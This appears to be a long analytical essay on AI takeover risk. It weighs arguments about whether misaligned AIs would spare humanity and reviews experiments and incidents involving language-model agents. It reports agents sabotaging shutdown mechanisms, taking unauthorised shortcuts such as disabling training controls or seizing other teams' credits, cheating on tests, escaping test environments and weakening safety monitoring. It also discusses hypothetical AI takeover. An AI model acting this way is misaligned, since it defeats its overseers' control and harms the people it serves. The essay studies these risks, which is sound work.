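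Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, whose AIs don't seek power but spend more than 99% of what they produce on worthless projects of their own. People tolerate this because whoever refuses to use the AIs falls behind. They also prefer AIs that flatter them to AIs that warn them, and they adopt ideologies that excuse the waste. Rival countries can't agree to stop because none will let another's AI inspect its own AI closely enough to confirm that it would keep a promise. Davidson found this scenario coherent but not very likely, and he found it even harder to believe that people would carry on once they saw that they were going to die.

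*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different part of such scenarios, the assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose control. That assumption needs a defence, since a society with failing institutions might struggle to build chip factories. It would be easier to defend once machines could build the factories themselves.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether keeping control of AI would require a one-time sacrifice or a continuing one. Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that ordinary competition could create a race to the bottom even if everybody had a perfectly aligned AI, because a company that waited for human approval would always be slower than one that didn't. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* disagreed, arguing that AIs which reliably accepted correction would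 solve this problem, because they could compete as hard as any others and still let people decide what to do with the proceeds.

One critic of the paper used a numerical example to show how a one-time delay for alignment work could affect a race. Suppose two companies are racing, the winner takes everything, and either may be up to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. Company A doesn't care whether people stay in control. Company B stops for a month to work on alignment, which succeeds half the time. The delay reduces B's chance of winning from a half to a third, and its chance of winning with people still in control is a sixth. The unsolved technical problem does more damage in this example than the competition, because it halves B's chance of success while the delay reduces it by a third. If both companies agreed to stop for the same month, B would still win half of all races.

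## Whether such an AI would spare people or the biosphere

Once misaligned AIs have taken over and people can no longer stop them, everyone might still survive if the AIs had a reason to leave them alone. Writers on both sides of this debate mostly agree that AIs without such a reason would kill people as their industry grew. They disagree about how likely the AIs are to have such a reason, since sparing people would take almost none of a very powerful AI's resources.

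### Soares's argument

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares explains why an AI with no concern for people would kill them. He starts from Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Living things also contain energy. The AI could get far more energy from the Sun, but Soares points out that it would still gain by using the biosphere too, as long as collecting that energy used less than it yielded.

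However, the gain would be small. By Freitas's figures, burning all life on Earth would release less energy than the planet absorbs from sunlight in ten days. An AI that captured the Sun's whole output would receive that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second.

People could die even if the AI had no use for their bodies. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. Long before that, its industry could take up the farmland or overheat the planet.

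Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, whose goals might conflict with those of the first. He thinks the first AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them all indefinitely. On this argument, the AI would have a reason to kill people deliberately even if it didn't want the land.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds similar reasoning into an economic model. The AI in the model maximises some good that people don't need, such as paperclips, and diverts all energy and materials to making it. Humanity's chance of survival is therefore zero from the moment the AI takes over, though in reality people would presumably take some time to starve. The result follows from the assumption that the AI gives no weight to human survival, so it isn't evidence of how likely such an AI is.

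### The price of sparing people

Paul Christiano replied in the comments on Soares's essay that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing people would increase the resources an AI could obtain by between a billionth and a trillionth. Sparing them would mainly delay the AI, which would have to build more slowly to keep the Earth habitable. He thought the delay would probably be more like a month than a year.

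By a rough calculation, the AI would lose only about one part in 66 billion of the resources it could ever use by waiting a month. Nearly all of those resources are in other galaxies, and the expansion of the universe is carrying some of them out of reach. A spacecraft travelling at almost the speed of light could still reach places up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and this distance shrinks by about one light year every year. In percentage terms, the volume of a sphere shrinks three times as fast as its radius, so a year's delay would put about one part in 5.5 billion of the resources out of reach, and a month's delay a twelfth of that.

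An AI collecting the Sun's energy would also give up little by leaving the Earth its sunlight. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, puts the Earth's share at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or about one part in 2.2 billion. If the AI's collectors couldn't move aside as the Earth passed, the AI could leave a gap along the Earth's whole orbit. It would then lose about 0.004% of the Sun's light, which is a hundred thousand times as much but still a small share.

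Yudkowsky doesn't find these small numbers reassuring. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion at the time. The same fraction of Arnault's wealth would be $77, but Arnault wouldn't send a stranger $77 just because he could afford to. Yudkowsky is right that an AI wouldn't have a reason to spare the Earth just because doing so would take few of its resources. This defeats the popular argument that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because space is so big.

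But it doesn't defeat Christiano's argument that even a very weak preference for sparing people would be enough, because sparing them would take so little of the AI's resources. Arnault would send the $77 if he cared about the stranger at all. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, and humanity would willingly spend more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens, or showing respect to gods that hardly anyone still believes in.

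Christiano gave a similar answer to the worry about a rival superintelligence. He said that even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to guarding against people and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from them. Another commenter added that assigning several superintelligent guards to every person would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

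These answers are weaker for an AI that has only just taken over. It might kill people because it couldn't yet be sure of controlling them, or to carry out threats it had made to force their surrender. Christiano considered this a likelier cause of mass death than complete indifference, and said the same of wars between AIs and of AIs with unusual preferences, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre. Overall, he put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

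### Whether an AI would care at all

Christiano thinks an AI might care slightly about people, mainly because people care slightly about weaker creatures. He thinks humanity would spend more than a millionth of its resources on those creatures, even though people evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. Developers, by contrast, train AIs on human writing and reward them for being kind. He therefore sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind than people are. He accepts that long enough training on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would remove it.

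Soares thinks an AI could care about people in many ways, most of which wouldn't help them. People who love wildlife might still want to rid animals of parasites, and an AI with a faint concern for something like humanity might likewise replace people with a version it preferred. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, lists other possibilities. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might also count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

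The supplement offers these as illustrations, not predictions. People survive in several of them, so they are better evidence that the future would go badly than that everyone would die. Soares said in the discussion that he hadn't thought much about outcomes in which people survive, because he cares mainly about what happens to the wider universe. One participant objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed. That seems right, and it is a good reason to treat extinction and disempowerment separately.

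An AI might also spare people because of how a third party might respond. It might expect to meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or suspect that it was in a simulation whose creators were testing how it treated the weak. Some philosophers also suggest acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict the other's behaviour. Soares found it plausible that an AI would sell recordings of human brains to aliens, but he considered the more exotic proposals confused. No evidence yet supports any of these ideas, so they deserve much less weight than what we can learn about how AIs treat people.

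### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, combined these considerations in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, the chance of human extinction is about 25%, and that about 50% of people would die on average across the possible outcomes. He describes the piece as "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

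He treats industrial expansion as the most important cause of death and works out its risk as follows:

1. Keeping people alive would delay the expansion by less than a year and probably by less than a month. Like Christiano, he thinks this would cost the AIs well under a billionth of their eventual resources.
2. There is perhaps an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because somebody else would reward them for it.
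3. There is about a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. This leaves a chance of roughly 70% that the motive exists and works (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).
4. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning that the AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources. This reduces the 20% chance of failure to about 15%.
5. The AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which improves people's chances a little further.

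Greenblatt concludes that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity in about 25% of takeovers, including the 15% in which it kills everyone.

An impatient AI might not act on a small motive to spare people or the biosphere. If it valued next year's results 1% less than this year's, it would count a month's delay as a loss of about 0.08%, which is about fifty million times the loss from galaxies that would move out of reach during that month. However, Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over, since a takeover takes time. It would also be more willing to accept a deal with people.

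An AI racing a rival could lose just as much by delaying. If each AI's industry doubled every year, an AI that paused for a month would end up with about 6% less industry than a rival that didn't. If industry doubled every month, the AI that paused would have half as much. Two AIs that cared slightly about people might therefore still kill them unless the AIs could agree to slow down together.

The AI might also never get round to sparing people or the biosphere. Human organisations are bad at pursuing goals that matter little to them, even when those goals would take few resources, and an AI could fail in the same way. Greenblatt thinks this is plausible but unlikely.

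He then adds two other causes of death:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including in extinction |
| AIs that want people dead | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

Because people feature so heavily in their training, AIs might develop a strange preference about them, such as wanting them dead or altered beyond recognition. The takeover itself could kill anywhere from almost no one to most of humanity. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill, for example with a pandemic, and failed takeover attempts by other AIs might also kill many people. But an AI that needed human allies might spare people for a while.

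Greenblatt's chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die. This adds roughly another 25 percentage points, so on average he expects a takeover to kill about 50% of people. He counts people as dead if the AI digitises them against their will or changes them into somebody completely different.

The total depends heavily on the 85% chance that an AI would care at least slightly about people. A reader who accepted most of the reasoning put that chance at only 10–15%, arguing that an AI with any useful concern for people would probably not have taken over. If the other numbers stayed the same, slight concern would save people in only about one takeover in ten, and industrial expansion would kill most of humanity in most of the others.

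Greenblatt's figures have also changed a lot. In the earlier discussion with Soares, he began with a 50% chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered this to about 20%. His breakdown helps show where people disagree, but the final figures don't deserve much trust. He thinks the difference between 25% and 90% shouldn't much affect what anyone does about AI, because takeover would be terrible either way.

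### Survival without a biosphere

People could survive in a world where nearly everything else had died. In the Redwood Research estimate, Greenblatt ranks what an AI might preserve by the resources it would take. Protecting the Earth from catastrophic damage would take the most, though Greenblatt still puts it at less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people physically alive in shelters would take less. Keeping them only as uploads (software copies of their brains) would take less still, perhaps a trillionth.

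Keeping people alive would take far less energy than the Earth receives from the sun. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is about 200,000 times that. Growing all their food under electric lamps might take a hundred times as much energy as their bodies use, but this would still be less than a thousandth of the sunlight. The AI could use the rest, along with the land and the oceans, for its own purposes.

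An AI with a very weak concern for human survival would have a reason to put people in shelters and let the oceans boil. If it cared about what people wanted, it might protect more of the biosphere, since most people would like to keep forests and whales. But there are many wild species that no one would think to ask it to save. A takeover is presumably more likely to ruin the biosphere than to kill everyone, and Greenblatt's figures for human deaths don't reflect this difference.

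### Almost everyone or almost no one

One critic of Greenblatt's estimate argues that a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or all of them. The critic gives a 63% chance that less than 1% of humanity dies, a 29% chance of extinction or near-extinction, and an 8% chance of anything in between. These figures include the possibility that no takeover happens. If one happens, the critic expects about 89% of people to die.

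The main reason is that people would fight back if they learned that the oceans were going to boil. Either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Defences also tend to fail all at once. Hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic until they are full, and an army protects civilians until it loses. The critic compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

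The point about resistance is sound, because an AI that wanted to spare people would first have to disarm them quickly and with little bloodshed. But people are spread across the world, unlike the passengers on an airliner. Some of the worst disasters in history have had intermediate death tolls. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of the people in Europe. A weak AI that released a pandemic and then lost the war that followed could easily kill a similar share of humanity.

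### What other species suggest

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez draws a more hopeful conclusion from ecology. He points out that species with conflicting interests and very unequal power seldom wipe each other out. They usually settle into one of three relationships:

- Mutualism, in which both sides benefit. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves find it easier to catch rodents there.
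- Avoidance, in which conflict costs more than keeping apart. People could perhaps eradicate jellyfish, but they find it easier to swim somewhere else.
- Indifference, in which the stronger species pays the weaker one no attention. Most people never think about plankton.

Brennan-Marquez expects a misaligned AI to treat people in one of these ways. He argues that its greater ability would not make extermination more likely, because it would also make cooperating with people or avoiding them easier. He suggests that bees worried about humans in 10,000 BC would have been right to see a danger but would have overestimated it, since people turned out to need pollination.

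He admits that indifference can be destructive, citing the plants and animals of the rainforest, but this exception is much more important than he allows. Farms now cover nearly half of the world's habitable land, and people and their livestock make up about 95% of all mammals by weight. In 2019 IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated that about a million species were at risk of extinction. It found that the biggest cause was changes in how people use land and sea, though hardly anyone wished those species harm.

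People mostly leave plankton alone because they don't want to build on the open ocean. Orangutans have done much worse because they live in forests that people want for palm oil. An AI that expanded across the Earth would want the places where people live and grow food, so our position would be closer to the orangutan's. The number of species that people ignore is therefore weak evidence of how the AI would treat us.

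Even a useful species is safe only while it remains useful. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell after the invention of the car. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Many of today's horses are kept because people enjoy having them.

Still, the record of extinctions offers some support for Brennan-Marquez. People have driven roughly 1% of known vertebrate species to extinction since 1500, while many more survive in smaller numbers, often in nature reserves, so humanity might survive an indifferent AI in a much reduced state. But people set up most of those reserves because they cared about wildlife, and human expansion has been slow compared with an industry that doubles every year.

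### Trade instead of conquest

AIs might also leave people alone because trade is more profitable than fighting. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make this argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* about AIs with only moderate power. Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company has a reason to switch off or retrain a misaligned AI, and the AI has a reason to resist. The two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

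A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue the other for breaking it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. People might then give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for some cancer. Over time, many such small bargains could become worth more to both sides than winning a war that would end the trade. The threat of a fine could also deter an AI that had property to lose.

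Suppose an AI has an even chance of winning a war that would bring it $100 billion, and gets nothing if it loses. The war is worth $50 billion to it on average. If trade with people brings in $10 billion a year, peace is the better choice for any AI that looks more than five years ahead. But if the AI becomes certain to win, and people's work is worth only $1 billion a year to it, trade would take a century to bring in what the AI could seize at once. Salib and Goldstein's argument is therefore strongest before a takeover, when trade might prevent one.

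Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers the harder case of an AI that people can't punish. The AI gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc for paperclips, and people own the zinc. If several such AIs competed, people could flee from one that took too much. A single AI with a long-term interest in people would still have a reason to leave them enough to keep producing, much as a dictator who expects to rule for decades doesn't ruin the taxpayers. If it had no such interest, people could refuse to produce more than they needed to survive unless it paid them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is short-sighted.

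This conclusion holds only if the AI gains more from people's output than it would from replacing them. If people mine 100 tonnes of zinc a year and the AI takes half, it gets 50 tonnes a year indefinitely, which is soon better than seizing 100 tonnes once and getting nothing afterwards. But if robots could mine 1,000 tonnes a year from the same ground, the AI would gain more by removing the people, and a patient AI would have even more reason to do so than a short-sighted one.

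Salib and Goldstein answer these worries with the law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. AIs might be so productive at their best work that they would pay people to do the rest. Yudkowsky accepts the law and gives an example in which trade cuts the work one country does for its hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25, and the other country's from 50 to 45. But the law shows only that trade can be better than no trade, not that the stronger country gains more from trading than from taking the weaker country's land.

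In the earlier farmland example, the land that feeds one adult could earn about $2,200 a year from solar panels. If cheap machines had driven wages down to $1 an hour, that adult's 2,000 hours of work a year would be worth only $2,000, so an AI that cared only about profit would use the land for solar panels instead of food. If electricity became much cheaper while wages stayed the same, feeding people would be more profitable.

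AIs might still respect people's property because they want others to respect their own. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving each AI ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and of the computers it needs, and argues that a system of rights would protect AIs from one another as well as from people. An AI might also expect newer models to overtake it, and so avoid setting a precedent for robbing the weak. Similarly, younger people could easily outvote those over 80 and take their savings, but they don't, partly because they hope to be old themselves.

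This gives AIs a reason to have property law, but they could restrict its protection to themselves. In 1884 and 1885, European governments met in Berlin without inviting any Africans and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, which helped them avoid fighting each other. Trade didn't protect Native Americans for long either. European settlers bought furs from them for centuries, and some land too, but took much more land by force once they wanted it for farms.

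## What experiments on present AI systems show

No current AI could take over the world or run an economy of machines, so researchers can test only parts of the argument. They put language models in small simulations to see whether the models stop when they have enough, leave some of a shared resource for others, and avoid taking more power than a task needs. Models often overshoot a target or exhaust a shared resource, but in recent tests they have rarely taken power they didn't need.

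### Potatoes and homeostasis

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested whether two small and now old language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could pursue goals that involve limits and trade-offs. These included homeostatic goals, which penalise too much of something as well as too little. Each model played four text-only games ten times each, with 100 steps per run. At every step it received the full history of the game, with a separate score for each objective, and replied with one or two numbers.

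| Game | What good play requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest potatoes that regrow faster when more are left | A steady, moderate harvest | Neither model managed it |
| Keep one bodily measure near a target | Consume when it is low, wait when it is high | Both mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent measures near their targets | The same, for both measures | Both models drove one measure far above its target |
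| Collect two goods, each worth less the more one has | Collect roughly equal amounts | Both tended to collect only one |

Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, which slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini harvested too little. Under the regrowth formula, a full field of 20 potatoes can supply 5 at every step. In one run, GPT-4o mini eventually repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 potatoes while the field stayed full, so it left two-fifths of the available harvest in the ground.

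The failures with two measures look more like the behaviour of a paperclip maximiser. In one run, GPT-4o mini played correctly for about 40 steps, then kept raising the second measure until it was more than 200 above the target. In another, it consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, and by the end more than 300 per step. The measure finished about 11,000 above its target of 100. The game gave one point for each unit consumed but deducted ten for each unit of excess, so a step near the end earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

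In the game with two goods, the models started with 110 units of one good and 120 of the other, and could collect up to ten units in total at each step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku had nearly equal totals after seven steps but kept favouring the first good, and for the last 90 steps it collected ten units of that good and none of the other. By my calculation from the scoring formula, this earned about 254 points for harvesting, compared with about 337 for an even split, and the penalty for imbalance in the last step alone was 460. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their play, but some runs still failed.

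Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models understood the games, since the failures usually came after a period of good play and long before the history grew too long for the models to read. They suggest several explanations for the failures. The models may copy their own recent moves instead of responding to the scores. Training may have taught them to assume that more is better when in doubt, or to add scores together in a way that makes neglecting one objective acceptable. Long repetition might also disturb the network's internal state.

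The experiment can't separate these explanations, but copying could account for much of the behaviour. A text predictor given 15, 20, 25 and 30 will naturally continue with 35, even if it has no preference for more. Copying would also explain the harmless cycle of 2, 3, 4, which an urge to maximise would not. Running the games without the history, which the models don't need to play well, would help test this. Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often each failure occurred, and their tables show selected runs. They have good evidence that small models can behave like runaway maximisers even when the scores indicate that they should stop, but newer models may not do the same.

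### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of whether language models can manage a shared resource. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. If each copy catches 10 tonnes a month, the lake refills every month and each copy catches 120 tonnes in a year. If fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the fishery collapses. Two other versions use the same mathematics with pasture or clean river water instead of fish.

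Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs of each version. Most models did not last 12 months in any run. Several took all 100 tonnes in the first month, which gave each agent 20 tonnes instead of the 120 it could have taken over the year. GPT-4o did best, lasting the year in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4 Turbo with 40%.

Many of the agents seem to have misjudged the consequences of their catches. When Piatti and colleagues added a reminder of how much everyone could take without shrinking the stock, groups lasted about four months longer on average. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by about 22% more.

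One variation comes close to testing an indifferent AI. After four GPT-4o agents had fished together for three months, a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The share of groups that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a larger effect from a model trained to be antisocial. When researchers put it among four agents that could sustain the fishery on their own, no group lasted 12 months. In one run, the antisocial agent planned how to excuse its catch before making it.

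### Does better reasoning help?

The GovSim results suggested that more capable models would look after a commons better, but later experiments have only partly supported this. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared resource instead of taking from it. Each round, seven agents receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally. If all seven share one pool, each token an agent contributes brings the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.23 to the contributor. Agents can also join a group whose members may reward or punish each other.

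Conventional language models contributed generously, averaging 18.7 tokens for Llama 3.3 70B and 13.7 for GPT-4o. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less, averaging 5.4 for o1-mini and 9.2 for o1-preview. In 69% of cases o1-mini gave a quarter of its tokens or less, which the conventional models never did.

It isn't clear that reasoning itself was responsible. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of one model, o3-mini, from low to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but the share of very small contributions also rose, from 7% to 30%. The prompts gave the agents no goal, so a reasoning model might have treated the game as a textbook puzzle with a selfish solution.

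*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that ambiguity by telling agents to maximise the group's revenue and ensuring that they lost nothing by helping. Ten agents had tasks that required pieces of information held by the others, and they could send each other copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 79% of the best possible result and o3-mini 50%, but the more capable o3 achieved only 17%. Across eight models, general capability had almost no correlation with performance.

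To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% of the best possible result when a program answered every request for information, but 15% when a program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. The model could evidently do the tasks but often failed to share information. A small bonus for sharing helped models with this problem. The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered 95% of requests in ordinary play, yet its performance fell to 17% when the program made the requests, so the number of requests may have been part of the difficulty.

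In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues again studied a resource that could run out. Four copies of a model played electricity users who generated some of their own power and shared a reserve that replenished itself. The instructions told each agent to maintain its own supply and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity. The agents couldn't communicate. Together, they needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve.

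GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could replace at least 11 kilowatt-hours per round. When it could replace only 9.2, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. At the start, the agents could have closed the gap by cutting their total night-time use by about 5%.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain this result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued the next round's electricity 95% as much as the present round's, but would drain the reserve if the figure were 90%. The models behaved like the less patient users, though poor planning could produce the same behavior. More reasoning effort greatly reduced depletion by Gemini but made no significant difference for GPT or Grok.

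Better reasoning can also save a group while harming some of its members. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the five agents in a GovSim fishery write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law could limit catches, redistribute fish or exile a member, and each agent needed 7 units of fish a month to survive. Rehm ran eight models five times each. When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups that could make laws lasted the year without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups that could not, though the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

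Rehm then shrank the lake until it could feed only four agents. One group in 40 got through the year without starvation. When the agents used extended reasoning, 11 groups did, and all 11 had removed members. When the groups instead started with a reserve of 100 units, 11 also avoided starvation, and ten of them kept all five members.

The agents often drafted exile laws but usually voted them down. In a separate test, the same law got 8% of votes when the ballot named the agent who would have to leave, and 55% when the ballot named nobody and the removal would happen later. This is worrying if we hope an AI's scruples will protect people, because an expanding industry could do most of its harm to people whom no plan mentions.

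### A separate agent for each user

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested newer models on more ordinary work, comparing a single agent that acted for everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Their 77 scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for software changes. The teams generally did worse across five models, though not every model did every kind of task. When Claude Opus 5 managed the computing budget, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, teams that could communicate achieved 30%, and teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7%.

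Inaction and unfinished work were bigger problems than greed. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Larger teams also did worse when they spent more of the budget on jobs they never finished. GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, so an agent that overrides other people's wishes can look better when judged by total output.

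Communication didn't always help either. In the clinic, agents had to move routine appointments to make room for urgent patients. Opus 5 agents succeeded about 70% of the time when they could message each other and 81% of the time when they couldn't, although they could still read shared patient notes. Many agents failed because they offered urgent patients a later date or a place on a waiting list.

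Better instructions solved much of this. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Adding a team leader with orders to put the most valuable jobs first also helped with the computing budget. Such remedies require someone with authority over the whole group, and rival companies and countries usually have no one in that position.

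### Taking power that a task doesn't need

In one early test of instrumental goals, models often sabotaged a mechanism that was about to shut them down. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites later work showing that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this behaviour. Other early tests with alarming results used dramatic fictional situations, in which a model might have been playing a role.

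Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed seven ordinary computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team's cloud-computing budget is about to run out, and the agent can either scale down services and request an extension or take another team's credits without approval. In another, the agent can ask for more time to train a model or disable the controls that are about to end the training.

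Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases and took the shortcut in roughly 17% of their runs, compared with 2% for the other eight models. Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. This is roughly what one would expect if models take resources to complete a task and not as an end in itself. However, some shortcuts, such as moving tokens between accounts to pass an audit, have little to do with power, and two of the eight test conditions permitted the shortcut.

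Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, also found low rates of power-seeking. Seven models carried out 2,800 tasks as administrators of a Linux computer, and AI judges looked for actions that gave them more power than they needed. For example, an agent that had to set up secure logins might also add its own key so that it could get back in. In some conditions, the instructions threatened to terminate the agent if it passed too few tests. After correcting for the judges' errors, Azarm and colleagues estimated that models sought power in 0 to about 5% of tasks. The judges detected power-seeking every time when the prompts explicitly told models to seek power, so the low rates are probably not due to an insensitive test. Cheating on tests and resisting changes to a goal were more pronounced problems.

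These benchmarks test finished models, so they can't show whether training that rewards results makes a model more inclined to seek power. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) compares versions of one model, OLMo-3, from successive points in its training. It uses 76 tasks from the InstrumentalEval benchmark, on topics such as evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception. Another model judges whether each answer contains this kind of reasoning. The paper cautions that such answers don't establish that the model has a corresponding goal, or that it would behave the same way elsewhere.

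### Incidents and METR's review

Agents have also overstepped their instructions outside these experiments. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. Paliskara and colleagues mention a group of agents that took over a public wiki, though their shared goal was to solve a security task. In October, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The company said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

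These incidents show that agents sometimes acquire access or remove restrictions when nobody intended them to. They don't show that the agents wanted lasting control, and a list of incidents can't establish how often agents behave this way.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a pilot risk assessment of the AI agents they use internally, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It considered Anthropic's risk report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and was not confident that the report's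 methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the low risk from present models is a poor guide to the risk from more capable ones.

### From small simulations to a real economy

Decisions about a simulated lake have no real consequences, and small changes to a prompt can greatly change the results. In Rehm's test, changing one sentence of the prompt raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. The percentages in these studies therefore describe particular models under particular instructions. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test, or worse because it treats the situation as a story and plays the villain.

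Many of the failures also showed a lack of competence. An agent that loses control of two simple numbers after 40 steps is unlikely to be able to run a steel industry. The catastrophe requires an AI that pursues a harmful goal skilfully for years, and more skilful models might stop making these mistakes. The evidence on this is mixed, since larger models did better in GovSim but o3 did worse than o3-mini at sharing information.

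Still, researchers using different models and games have repeatedly seen groups of agents exhaust a resource that every member needed. This can happen without hostility, as in the energy experiment, where each agent only had to protect its own supply. These results support the claim that a group of AIs can do damage that none of them intends. They are weaker evidence about how an economy would behave, because real companies can make contracts, and governments can punish rule-breakers.

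Low rates of power-seeking are less reassuring when an agent performs many tasks. An agent that took an unauthorised shortcut in 2% of tasks would do so 20,000 times in a million tasks. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, since the researchers chose tasks that encouraged shortcuts, but one serious case could be enough to cause a catastrophe if the agent were very capable.

Most of these experiments give instructions to models that developers have already trained to be considerate. Researchers could test the argument more directly by training a capable model for a long time on results alone, then checking whether it still protects a river when doing so earns no reward.

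## How likely the catastrophe is

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, ranging from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. People don't always mean the same thing by "doom", which might be extinction or permanent disempowerment, but much of the disagreement is real. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments in hundreds of podcast interviews. Guests who disagreed about existential risk mostly differed over forecasts and what causes what, and seldom over values or what AI can do now. LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they differ on how quickly capable AI will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

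### Carlsmith's six premises

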